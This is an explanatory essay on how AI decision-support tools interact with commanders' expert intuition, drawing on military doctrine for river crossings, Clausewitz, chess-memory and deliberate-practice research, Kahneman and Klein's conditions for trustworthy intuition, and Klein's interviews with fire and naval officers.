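# AI decision support and the expert judgement of commanders

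## What commanders decide and what decision-support systems do

A commander has authority over a military unit or an emergency response and answers for its decisions. A colonel with several thousand soldiers and a fire officer in charge of the crews at a burning warehouse both act on reports that are late, incomplete and sometimes false. Experienced commanders often rely on expert intuition, a fast judgement based on recognising a situation from past experience, without step-by-step analysis. Military commanders of all but the smallest units also have a staff of officers who gather information, work out options and give advice.

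AI decision-support systems now do part of the staff's work. They filter information, make predictions or recommend actions, and a person makes the decision. Armed forces wanted this kind of help long before machine learning, and analysts gave them mathematical models of air combat, weather and whole campaigns. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, argue that newer sensors, data and algorithms have revived an old hope of accurately seeing and predicting events on the battlefield. The mostly American products they reviewed include software for mapping enemy forces, choosing artillery targets and drafting plans. The effect of such software on its users' judgement depends a good deal on which part of a decision it helps with.

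### A river crossing, from order to decision

A US brigade commander who has to cross a defended river is responsible for between 3,000 and 5,000 people, since a division has three brigades and 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers, according to Defense News (2023). Colonel Aaron Cox, whose engineers had built crossings in a large exercise in Texas that year, called such a crossing "one of the most difficult things to do".

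The main difficulty is time, because soldiers and vehicles can reach the far bank only as fast as boats, rafts and bridges carry them. In its manual *Combined Arms Gap-Crossing Operations* (2008), the U.S. Army describes the crossing as a race between attacker and defender to build up forces on the far side. If the attacker loses that race, the enemy can destroy the small force stranded there while the rest waits to cross. There may be few usable sites, and both sides can usually identify them.

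US staffs plan such an operation through the military decision-making process, which the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) breaks into seven steps. The first is receipt of the mission. The division tells the brigade what ground to take and draws a line on the far side to mark how much of it the attackers must hold. The brigade commander then divides up the time left before the attack. As a rule, subordinate units get at least two-thirds of it for their own preparation, so if 36 hours remain, the brigade staff has at most 12.

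In the second step, mission analysis, the staff uses incoming reports to build a picture of the situation. Terrain teams supply the width and depth of the river and the state of its banks. Engineers can measure the current by timing a floating stick, and for planning they multiply the result by 1.5, since water runs faster in midstream and on the outside of bends. The intelligence section maps where the defenders, their obstacles, their guns and their reserves are likely to be, partly from observation and partly by inference from how the enemy usually fights. The engineer then turns the terrain data into crossing rates, which the planners use to work out which schemes are possible at that river.

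Next the staff drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, to put to the commander. One might be to cross upstream, where the roads are good but an enemy reserve is close. Another might be to cross downstream, where the defence is thin but the banks need hours of work. Planners first work out how to take the final objective, then check whether forces would build up quickly enough on the far bank, and start again if not. A brigade making the main attack generally needs two sites for assault boats or swimming vehicles and at least two more for rafts or bridges.

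The staff tests each draft in a war game, a turn-by-turn rehearsal on the map. One side acts, the other reacts, and the first adjusts. An intelligence officer plays the enemy commander realistically and tries to win. The engineer asks what happens if a site takes longer to open than planned, or if enemy fire closes it. After each turn, the officer running the game decides the losses, usually with a calculator that compares the two sides' combat power, and then uses experience to adjust the result for factors such as morale.

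The staff then compares the courses of action, often in a table that scores each one against agreed criteria. The Army acknowledges that these scores can mislead. If the staff ranks the options on fuel and on casualties and adds up the ranks, a gallon of fuel can count as much as a casualty. The staff recommends one course of action. The commander may accept it, change it, or reject every option and send the staff back to work. The last step is to turn the choice into orders.

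The commander has already shaped the result by the time the staff compares plans, because the staff works from the commander's guidance and the commander approves the criteria for the comparison. In practice, staffs also depart from the manual. Lance Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that staffs are used to producing one plan that the commander has already directed, "with two throwaways".

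### Where software enters

Software can help at almost every step. During mission analysis, image-recognition programs can scan drone footage and mark vehicles on the far bank, and other programs can merge those detections with radar tracks and patrol reports on one map. A prediction tool can estimate where the enemy reserve will move once the first boats are in the water. A targeting tool can rank the enemy's guns by how urgently the brigade should hit them and match each to a weapon. Language models can draft the courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental program that produces several at once. Some vendors and officials have proposed also giving each one a probability of success.

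Probasco and colleagues sort these functions into awareness, planning and prediction, and observe that vendors routinely blur the distinctions. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, puts several of the functions on the same screen. The categories are still useful because the reasons for trusting the output differ so much between them. Engineers can test a program that calculates whether an observer on a given hill can see a given stretch of river, because that is a matter of geometry. More data does not remove the uncertainty about an enemy commander's next move, just as a record of past coin tosses does not reveal the next one. Few combat models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

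Detection falls between the two. It deals with physical objects, but a model can fail in surroundings unlike those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises flooded buildings in Houston but may do poorly in Germany, where the towns look different from above. Enemies also try to deceive observers. Before the US Ninth Army crossed the Rhine in March 1945, it staged a false build-up near Düsseldorf with inflatable vehicles, dummy engineer parks and invented radio traffic. Smoke covered the riverfront by day for eight days, until the Germans stopped taking it as a sign of attack. A modern program that counted vehicles and radio signals might well have produced a thorough-looking map that marked Düsseldorf as the crossing point.

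Some tools only show information, such as a map of river depths, while others also recommend an action, such as crossing the brigade at the northern site. Wording alone can change which kind a tool is. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one reporting that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second leaves the user to decide whether the present case resembles the past ones.

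The division between what commanders decide and what decision-support systems do is less clear than it seems. If a program hides doubtful detections, it determines which stretches of riverbank look empty to the commander. A ranked list of targets is in effect advice, whatever it is called. For a brigade commander, the practical test is how much of the reasoning they can see and challenge. A staff officer who prefers one site over another can explain why and answer questions in the war game, but a bare score gives the commander very little to question.

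### Three questions that people confuse

Claims that AI improves or damages command decisions usually mix up three questions: whether the person and the machine together decide better today, whether experts keep their unaided skill (the ability to perform well without the machine), and whether beginners acquire that skill at all.

Many experiments have tested how well people and AI perform together, nearly all of them outside the military. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, covering 370 measured effects from 106 experiments by MIT Sloan's count. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, though a combination can do so and still beat the unaided person. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations did better at creating content,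 and they tended to gain where people alone outperformed the AI. A river crossing involves both kinds of task, since drafting courses of action is closer to creating and picking one is deciding. The pooled studies included tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, so the average is weak evidence about how any particular staff would perform.

The terms for the other two questions come from medicine. Deskilling is the loss of an unaided skill that a person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during the learning years. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced both terms along with a third, mis-skilling, for bad habits that people pick up from a machine's errors. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the literature's explanation that clinicians who hand a task to software lose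 chances to repeat it, to have their mistakes corrected and to consolidate what they know. Their work shifts from doing the task to supervising it. This explanation is a hypothesis, and how far deskilling or never-skilling happens in practice has to be measured.

A river crossing shows how the joint performance of commander and software can improve while the commander's unaided skill declines. Suppose, as an invented case, that a colonel who has planned many crossings adopts software that merges the drone footage, works out crossing rates and drafts four courses of action in an hour. The staff has time to war-game all four, and the plan is better than the one the colonel would have produced without help. Two years of exercises go the same way. Then enemy jamming cuts the connection on the night of an attack, and the colonel has a paper map, a patrol report on the current and a few hours to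 choose a site. If the colonel now chooses more slowly and less well than before the software arrived, unaided skill has declined, and the good plans from the exercises would not have revealed the loss.

A young captain on the same staff has never calculated a crossing rate by hand or defended a site against a sceptical engineer, because the software had already supplied the answer. The captain has no such skill to lose, but may also be unable to recognise a bad recommendation, since that takes some idea of what a good one looks like. The same program could instead help the captain learn. If it made the captain choose first and then showed where the plan failed, it might offer fifty practice crossings in the time it takes to organise one exercise. The captain would then learn more, even if the decisions the captain and the software make together were no better than before.

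These skills also affect how well officers and machines perform together. If combinations do best where the human partner is strong, as Vaccaro and colleagues found, an army that lets unaided skill decline may lose some of the benefit of pairing officers with machines. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the same meta-analysis with a focus on learning and feedback. This loss is not certain, however. If the machine becomes much better than any officer at picking sites, the officer's skill matters less in ordinary use but more when the link fails.

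A career doesn't divide neatly into learning years and expert years. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors with decades of general experience may still meet a condition of which they have almost no mental picture. Commanders have the same kind of gaps. In a study described in the Association of the U.S. Army notice *Paper Urges Army to Prioritize River Crossing Operations*, Major Aditya Iyer argues that two decades of counter-insurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan left the US Army short of practice at crossing defended rivers. A colonel with two combat tours might be expert at reading a village but a novice at crossing a river. Despite the colonel's seniority, software that picks the crossing site raises the risk of never-skilling, in which the colonel never learns to choose one.

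### Why commanders are hard to study

The lack of practice that troubles Iyer also makes commanders' judgement hard to study. A study of radiologists can draw on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but an officer may serve a whole career without commanding one opposed river crossing, so researchers seldom have a series of comparable decisions to score. Developers face the same shortage of combat examples when they train a model.

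When a real case does occur, the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Russian forces tried to cross the Donets in 2022 and failed. The U.S. Army's *Russian River Crossing Failure During the Battle of the Siverskyi Donets* records that most of the bridges were already down, and that crossing elsewhere let the Russians choose favourable ground. The Ukrainians knew this too. The defeat alone cannot show whether the commander chose badly or chose sensibly and met a defender who had guessed right, and nobody can rerun the battle with the other course of action to find out.

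Larger samples of battles help only to a limited extent. Gallitelli cites a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which its compiler uses to show that force ratios and rates of advance affect results. Morale, surprise, cohesion and luck also affect results, and attempts to quantify them have drawn heavy criticism. Measuring success can also distort the records used to measure it. In Vietnam, US units inflated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors, and in a later study only 2 per cent of American commanders rated the body count an effective measure of success. Whether a plan worked is also the wrong test by the US Army's own standard. The Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on division planning in large-scale combat, includes the principle that a good plan is one that helps people act effectively when events depart from it.

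Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Military leaders tend to keep reports of failures inside official channels. Probasco and colleagues urge them to release at least some, so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes. Probasco and colleagues had no exact information about how decision-support systems work inside, so they based their account of what the systems do on advertisements, official statements and requests for proposals.

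## Theories of how expert intuition forms

Officers tried to explain the quick judgement of good commanders long before anyone could measure it. The best-known explanation is by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who served in the Napoleonic Wars. Twentieth-century psychologists studied the same question in chess players, musicians and firefighters, who are much easier to test than generals.

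### Clausewitz on the commander's glance

In *On War*, Clausewitz writes that a commander works amid danger, physical strain, uncertainty and chance, and that three-quarters of what the commander needs to know is uncertain to some degree. New reports arrive a few at a time and can leave the commander better informed but less sure. To act well, the commander needs the ability to see a trace of the truth in the confusion, which Clausewitz calls coup d'oeil (French for "glance"), and the courage to follow it, which he calls determination ("resolution" in an older English translation).

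Coup d'oeil originally meant judging time and distance by eye, a skill that mattered most to cavalry. Clausewitz extends the term to any sound decision made in the heat of action, such as spotting the right point to attack. He defines it literally as the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind misses or reaches only after long study.

Clausewitz defined determination as courage in the face of responsibility, which differs from courage under fire. Determination overcomes doubt, so an officer who never had doubts has not shown it. Clausewitz had known clever people who feared no responsibility and still could not make up their minds. He had also noticed that bold junior officers often lose their determination on promotion. They now see the consequences of a mistake, their surroundings are new, and those most used to acting on the spur of the moment become the most timid. He concluded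 that each rank needs its own talent.

Much of what a commander recognises at a glance comes from experience. Officers learn how troops react to a surprise or a flank attack, and how much bolder soldiers become in pursuit. Experience also helps commanders picture the ground, since they see only fragments of it and have to combine them into a map in their imagination. Clausewitz thought this ability was largely a natural gift, but that practice improves it. Puységur, a celebrated quartermaster-general, used to say that early on he got lost whenever he had to fetch the password from a distance.

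Temperament decides whether a commander can still use good judgement under pressure. Stolid people stay calm but may lack the drive to act. Sensitive, even-tempered people respond quickly to small troubles but are overwhelmed by large ones. Excitable people can lead a charge that lasts minutes, but they tend to lose their composure in a day-long battle unless education and experience have taught them to control themselves. Clausewitz preferred people who are slow to rouse but feel deeply.

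Clausewitz also advises commanders in doubt to keep to their first opinion until a clear conviction forces them to change it, because otherwise they will always follow the latest vivid impression. He distinguishes this from obstinacy, which he describes as resisting better judgement out of a dislike of contradiction, but admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The rule is only as good as the first opinion, and he offers no way to check that opinion in advance. His evidence came from his own service and reading about campaigns, so he could describe what successful commanders seemed to have in common but could not test it.

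### Learning from past campaigns

Officers in peacetime cannot gain direct experience of war. As a substitute, Clausewitz proposed a way of studying past campaigns that he called critical analysis. The student establishes the facts, traces effects back to their causes, and then judges whether the commander chose good means, which requires considering means the commander did not use.

Clausewitz's rule is that nobody may fault a choice without naming a better one and showing why it is better. He applies it to the siege of Mantua, in northern Italy, in 1796. When an Austrian army marched to relieve the city, Napoleon gave up the siege and beat the approaching columns one after another. Critics had only admired this. Clausewitz points out that Napoleon lost siege guns he could not replace, and that a city close to surrender held out for another six months. He suggests that Napoleon could have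 stayed behind fortified lines around Mantua, with 40,000 excellent infantry against the 50,000 men coming to its relief. Generals under Louis XIV had often done this successfully, but the method had gone out of fashion and no critic had considered it.

The student should also try to consider only what the commander knew, and to ignore the result. Clausewitz concedes that nobody manages this completely. Hindsight affects any guess about what seemed likely at the time, and many motives were never recorded. He likens the resulting theory to a sensible tutor, who forms a young mind but does not lead the pupil by the hand for life, and he did not expect officers to carry it into battle as a set of rules.

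In *The Clausewitz Problem*, the historian Jon Sumida argues that the central method of Clausewitz's *On War* is for officers to re-enact a real commander's decision in their minds. Inexperienced leaders had taken Prussia to disaster in 1806, and Clausewitz feared that another untested generation might have to face France again. The student starts from the facts in the records and fills the gaps with informed guesses about such things as the commander's doubts, the state of the troops and the politics behind the campaign. Sumida calls the product synthetic experience and holds that reflecting on it improves intuition. On his reading, Clausewitz distrusted invented cases because their writers can easily build in unrealistic conditions. The student's main question is why the decision was hard. Sumida contrasts this with US Army teaching, which in 2009 still focused mostly on whether past decisions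 had been right. In an earlier article, *The Clausewitzian Ideal and Its Implications*, he adds that such study should help officers who have never led an army to learn more from real experience when it comes.

Other scholars accept only part of this reading. Kiesling (2010), a historian at the US Military Academy, praised it as an inspiration to anyone who teaches military history to soldiers. She also asked whether *On War* would look like a book about re-enactment if the philosopher R. G. Collingwood had not developed that idea in the twentieth century, and why so much of the book deals with other things. McCranor gives a partial answer in *On the Pedagogical Intent of Clausewitz's On War*, finding signs that Friedrich Schleiermacher, a contemporary of Clausewitz, influenced the book's teaching purpose. If so, the case for that purpose does not depend on similarities with later thinkers.

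That dispute is about what Clausewitz meant, not whether the method improves judgement. The method's weak point as training is the feedback it gives. A student who re-enacts Mantua learns what happened after Napoleon marched out, but can never learn what would have happened had he stayed. The exercise probably does more to help officers think of more options than to correct their sense of which one will work.

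### What chess players remember

Unlike war, chess offers thousands of comparable decisions, complete information and a rating for every serious player. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while weaker players often did not consider them.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess position to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, the master put back about 16 of some two dozen pieces and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three placed only a few. The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups, such as a king behind its pawns, and remembers each group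 as a single item. Random boards contain few such groups.

The experiment had only three players. With more players, Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that masters keep a slight advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. This still fits the explanation, since a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a joint paper by Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument about experts. Both accept Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Something in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory contains the answer. On this view, a commander understands a situation at a glance in the same way that anyone notices a friend sounds tired on the telephone. The paper repeats Chase and Simon's estimate that a chess master can recognise between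 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

People can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned the list into a teaching programme for new nurses. Recognition can also bring an action to mind. In a recognition-primed decision, an expert sees a situation as typical, thinks of one workable action, imagines carrying it out and then acts.

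The chess experiments give a plausible account of how expert intuition could form, but they do not settle whether war is regular enough for the same process to work for commanders. Remembering a position shows what a player has stored in memory, not how well the player decides. Chess also differs from war in that every piece is visible and the rules for moving it never change.

### How much practice explains

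If intuition is a store of patterns, years of service may not be enough to build it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that most people improve at a job until they are adequate and then level off, because routine work no longer challenges them. In his view, further progress takes deliberate practice, meaning repeated exercises aimed at a specific weakness, with prompt feedback and coaching. The US Army's Think Like a Commander training is based on this idea.

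Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer drew their best-known evidence in 1993 from violin students in Berlin. By their own estimates, the strongest students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, and students training to be music teachers for about 3,400. These estimates relied on the students' memories of childhood, and the study could not separate the effect of practice from any tendency of gifted children to practise more.

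Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim more broadly in 2014 by pooling 88 studies. Differences in the amount of deliberate practice accounted for roughly 25 per cent of the differences in performance in games, about 20 per cent in music and sport, around 5 per cent in education, and about 1 per cent or less in the professions. Practice was also more closely related to performance in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

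Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies counted activities that did not meet his definition, such as group sessions without a coach. The objection has some merit, especially for the professions, where there were few studies and hours of practice are hard to define. A low percentage also does not mean that practice is useless. If every surgeon in a study has trained for ten years, training will explain little of the difference between them, although none could operate without it. But the results are evidence against the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between good and outstanding performers. Kahneman and Klein also allow for talent, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

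For commanders, the finding about predictable activities matters most. An officer might practise hard for thousands of hours and gain little intuition if the events involved follow no learnable pattern.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman began to doubt intuition as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt that he knew the person and could predict how well they would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt the same confidence about every new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. The two expected to disagree and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

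Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning identifiable signs with stable links to the events that follow. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Without both conditions, a quick judgement may still be right, but only by luck.

Outcomes can be uncertain even when cues are valid. A skilled poker player loses many hands but still bets better than a novice over an evening. Kahneman and Klein class both poker and warfare as highly valid and highly uncertain. They put future share prices and long-term political forecasts at the opposite extreme, where hardly any valid cues exist. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, experienced political experts forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

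Expertise can vary almost as widely within a profession as between professions. In 1992 James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether research had found expertise in them. Livestock judges, test pilots and photo interpreters did well, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A military intelligence section includes people who interpret photographs and people who predict what an enemy will do, and the same officer may do both.

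Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and experience teaches the right lessons, from "wicked" ones, where feedback misleads. His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself and grew more confident with each case. Feedback can mislead commanders too. A colonel in Vietnam who judged his tactics by the inflated body counts, for example, would have learned the wrong lesson.

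Kahneman and Klein point out that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the expert who has them, so an expert's certainty is not evidence of being right. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and much less on how good the information is. Three reports of tanks in a wood make a consistent story even if they all come from the same frightened sentry. Klein thinks experts are better protected against overconfidence when their mistakes have direct consequences for them, as with weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse questions outside their field. He and Kahneman agree on judging an intuition by how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn its regularities, rather than by how sure the person feels.

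### The conditions applied to three decisions

The first example is a fire officer who has to decide whether the floor of a burning house will hold a crew. The strength of the floor depends on physical facts such as the material of the joists, the heat and how long the fire has burned. These produce signs that an officer can see, hear or feel, and nobody is trying to hide them. Feedback is quick because the officer soon sees whether the floor gives way. An experienced officer has attended many fires and talked through many more with colleagues. Both conditions therefore hold, and the officer's sudden sense that the floor is unsafe is worth acting on at once.

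Even in firefighting, the learning has gaps, because experienced officers seldom see a floor collapse. If an officer pulls the crew out and the fire dies down, nobody finds out whether the floor would have held, so some unnecessary withdrawals look like good decisions. Officers' intuition is also weaker in unfamiliar types of building, because they have had no chance to learn how those buildings fail.

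Suppose a battalion commander has to judge where an enemy company, a unit of a hundred or more soldiers, will attack. Some cues are reliable. Vehicles cannot cross a marsh, a company needs somewhere to assemble, and armies tend to repeat the methods they have trained in. Clausewitz thought theory works better for fighting a battle than for deciding how to use its results, because more of the battle is physical. He also thought junior commanders can see most of what they need to know. But the enemy commander also looks for the obvious route and may avoid it because it is obvious, or fake preparations, as the US Ninth Army did near Düsseldorf.

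Feedback on this decision is mixed too. The commander learns within hours or days where an attack came, but if none comes, cannot tell whether the guess was wrong or the defences deterred the enemy. A career includes few real attacks, and in exercises the opponents usually come from the commander's own army and think as it does. An experienced officer's intuition is therefore very useful for ruling out ground that a company could not use, but much less useful for predicting which of two good routes the enemy will prefer. Skill improves the odds of predicting correctly, but as in poker, it would show only over a long run of decisions.

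The hardest case is a ruler or general who has to judge whether a campaign will make a government yield. Austria made peace with Napoleon after he won at Austerlitz in 1805 and at Wagram in 1809, and Russia did so after Friedland in 1807. In 1812 he took Moscow and expected Tsar Alexander to make peace again. Alexander refused, and Napoleon had to retreat. Clausewitz says that no one could trace the chain of events to the decisions of the defeated princes. He concludes only that Napoleon read his opponents correctly in the earlier wars and misread Alexander in 1812.

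Neither condition is close to being met. The main cue is the resolve of a few people, who have strong reasons to hide it and may not know it themselves until they have to act. Feedback takes months or years, and the outcome has many possible explanations. There are also very few cases, and each one can change the next. Clausewitz thought that Napoleon had won partly through terror, and that years of fighting had worn the terror down by 1812. Napoleon's three successes could make him confident, but they were far too few to teach him when the method would stop working.

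War may have some weak regularities. For example, Sumida draws from *On War* the idea that a government fighting for its existence usually has more reason to hold out than its attacker has to continue the war. A planner who remembers this will at least ask how much the defender has at stake, but cannot use it to predict whether a particular government will give in by a given date.

People at the top make decisions of this last kind, and they have usually earned their confidence on smaller ones. Clausewitz saw officers keep their reputation from a lower post after promotion to a higher one, where they did not deserve it. Kahneman and Klein describe the same danger in other professions, where people who are skilled at one task become overconfident about a related one.

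The conditions for reliable intuition also matter for software. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared experts with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Where cues are weak, formulas have the advantage of applying them more consistently than people do. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of success, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Engineers could perhaps meet those requirements for predicting whether floors in burning houses will collapse. For predicting a government's will to resist, they would have as few cases to learn from as Napoleon did.

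### If war changes faster than experience

A sceptical soldier might still object that war changes too fast for stored patterns to be useful. An officer who learned where to hide vehicles before cheap drones were common could now get the crew killed by using the same places. By this argument, experience is harmful in a new kind of war because the old pattern still comes to mind and feels right.

Commanders' experience can remain useful as warfare changes, partly because patterns go out of date at different rates. Drones have changed what an enemy can see, but tired soldiers still make mistakes and a column of trucks still takes hours to cross a single bridge. Experts also often notice when a situation does not fit the patterns they know, an ability that Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. A good physician who realises that a case matches no familiar illness, for example,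 starts a slower, deliberate search for the diagnosis.

*The Decisive Moment* (Pfeifer and Merlo, 2011) supports both parts of the reply. It combines research on decisions under stress with the recollections of Joseph Pfeifer, a fire chief who was at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Pfeifer saw the first aircraft hit and gave his first orders almost automatically. The smoke looked like that of any high-rise fire, but he knew that nothing in his experience matched the event as a whole, and he made himself slow down and think. At 9:59 he was in the lobby of the North Tower when he heard a roar. He did not know that the South Tower had fallen, but the noise resembled other structural collapses he had heard, and he and those with him moved into a nearby passageway within seconds. In the darkness that followed, his knowledge of the building gave him a few moments to think, and he ordered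 all units out of the North Tower.

The same morning also supports the objection. Kahneman and Klein's example of experts without a chance to learn is a crew fighting a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the building's supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Pfeifer and Merlo write that nobody knew the fires were weakening the towers. Past experience helped the chiefs to recognise a collapse once it had begun, but not to foresee it. The account is also one survivor's, and officers who were badly misled by past experience are less likely to have survived to write their own.

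Pfeifer and Merlo mention a study in which Lawrence Shattuck, Merlo and a colleague found that experienced military leaders sampled a few sources of information before deciding and ignored the rest, while junior officers looked at everything available. Sampling saves time as long as the leaders know which sources matter. After a change in weapons or in the enemy, a source they have learned to skip may be the one that shows the change.

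## Interviews with experienced commanders

In the mid-1980s the US Army wanted computer programs that would help its staffs make better and faster decisions, and it needed to know how experienced commanders decided without them. The Army Research Institute hired a small company run by Gary Klein to find out. Klein's team began with fire officers, who make urgent decisions about life and property often enough to become good at it. It tried riding along on fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify the cost, so it relied on interviews.

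### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews from 1985 with 26 officers, mostly from Ohio and Indianapolis. They averaged 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. The researchers asked for difficult or unusual cases, and the officers described 32 incidents, including house fires, an overturned tanker of jet fuel and a gas leak. Most of the incidents had happened within the previous year.

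Each interview took about two hours. The officer told the whole story without interruption, and the interviewer then went back over it to build a timeline. At each point where the officer could have acted differently, the interviewer asked what the officer was trying to do, what they knew, which other options they had considered and what mistake a less experienced officer might have made. Because the researchers knew that their questions could shape the answers, they looked first for rules, calculation and comparison of options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

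Identifying these decision points took some judgement, because the officers rarely thought they had chosen between alternatives. When an officer could not name another option, the interviewer asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes had to suggest an option. The team counted a decision point wherever it could find at least two options. Coding one incident took three to seven hours. Colleagues read and criticised each analysis, but the team did not measure how often two people would agree if they coded the same interview independently.

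Most officers considered only one option. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to save time by comparing only two, and had thought this a radical idea. Of the 156 decision points, the team classed 127, or 81 per cent, as cases where the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. In 11 cases the officer had to invent an option. The team found signs of side-by-side comparison in 18 cases, or 11.5 per cent. The report's discussion gives 16, which doesn't change the conclusion.

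Even when officers compared options, they usually based their choice on one or two factors. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. The firefighter could climb what remained of the staircase or use a hand ladder, and the officer chose the ladder because it was safer.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station. A tank had ruptured in midwinter and the oil had caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The site had no water, and crews from six small towns had to work out who was in charge. The fire chiefs had never seen anything like it, and with no pattern to recognise, they started comparing options. They tried for two days to come up with a plan, spent the third day only on planning, and eventually called in consultants who knew fires of that size. One officer recalled that "our heads were like stone".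 Without this fire, the share of decisions that involved comparison falls to 10 out of 134, or about 7 per cent.

### How a recognition-primed decision works

Klein and his colleagues used these accounts to build the recognition-primed decision model, in which the commander first matches the situation to a prototype, a general picture formed from many similar cases. Officers who had attended hundreds of house fires rarely recalled one particular fire as a guide, and the team found only three decisions based on a specific earlier event. The commander uses the prototype to judge which cues matter, what to aim for, what should happen next and which action usually works.

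If there is time and something about the case seems unusual, the commander then checks that action by imagining it being carried out. If the imagined action works, the commander gives the order. If it almost works, the commander changes it, and if it fails, moves on to the next most typical action. The commander never scores two actions against each other. A workable order is therefore available at almost every moment, which matters when a fire is growing.

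A highway rescue shows the steps. A semi-conscious woman had come off an overpass and was lying face down across the metal bars that held up a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge saw that the immediate aim was to secure her, and he decided how to do it in less than a minute. The standard harness fastened from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and realised that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined fastening it from behind and thought it would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, but it had the same problems, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It had one buckle and could go on from behind, so he ordered it.

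The belt was too big because it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and when the woman began to slide off the bars she slipped through it. Another crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The lieutenant realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists, but rescuers no longer thought of rope as a main tool, and it had not occurred to him. The model explains how he found a plausible action so quickly, but it does not imply that the action was good.

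Expectations matter most when events do not match them. In another incident, a captain led a crew into a house and sprayed water on flames at the back. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. The captain did not know what was wrong but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, and the captain escaped through a window. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain put the decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues offer a plainer explanation, which is that the heat, noise and effect of water did not fit together as they usually do at a fire.

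### Naval officers, wildfires and cameras

The US Navy became interested in this research after one of its Aegis cruisers, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Aegis is a radar and missile system that officers in the ship's combat centre use to decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced crew members and analysed 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues published a journal article on the subject, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, in 1996.

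Of the 183 decisions, 103 (56 per cent) were about what was happening, for example what an unidentified aircraft was doing. The officers usually made these judgements by matching what they saw to a known pattern. When no pattern fitted, they put together a story that would explain the facts. They compared several options in only 5 per cent of their decisions about what to do. Once an officer had decided whether an aircraft was an airliner or an attacker, there were usually few options left to compare.

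*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes a larger operation, in which observers at command posts studied 17 experienced members of two national teams as they directed thousands of people fighting a forest fire. Across 110 decision points, the commanders mostly relied on recognition when deciding how to fight the fire, but mostly compared several options on questions of organisation and negotiation, which made up 28 per cent of the decisions. They also depended on other people's reports, whereas a fire officer at a burning house can see the smoke and feel the heat.

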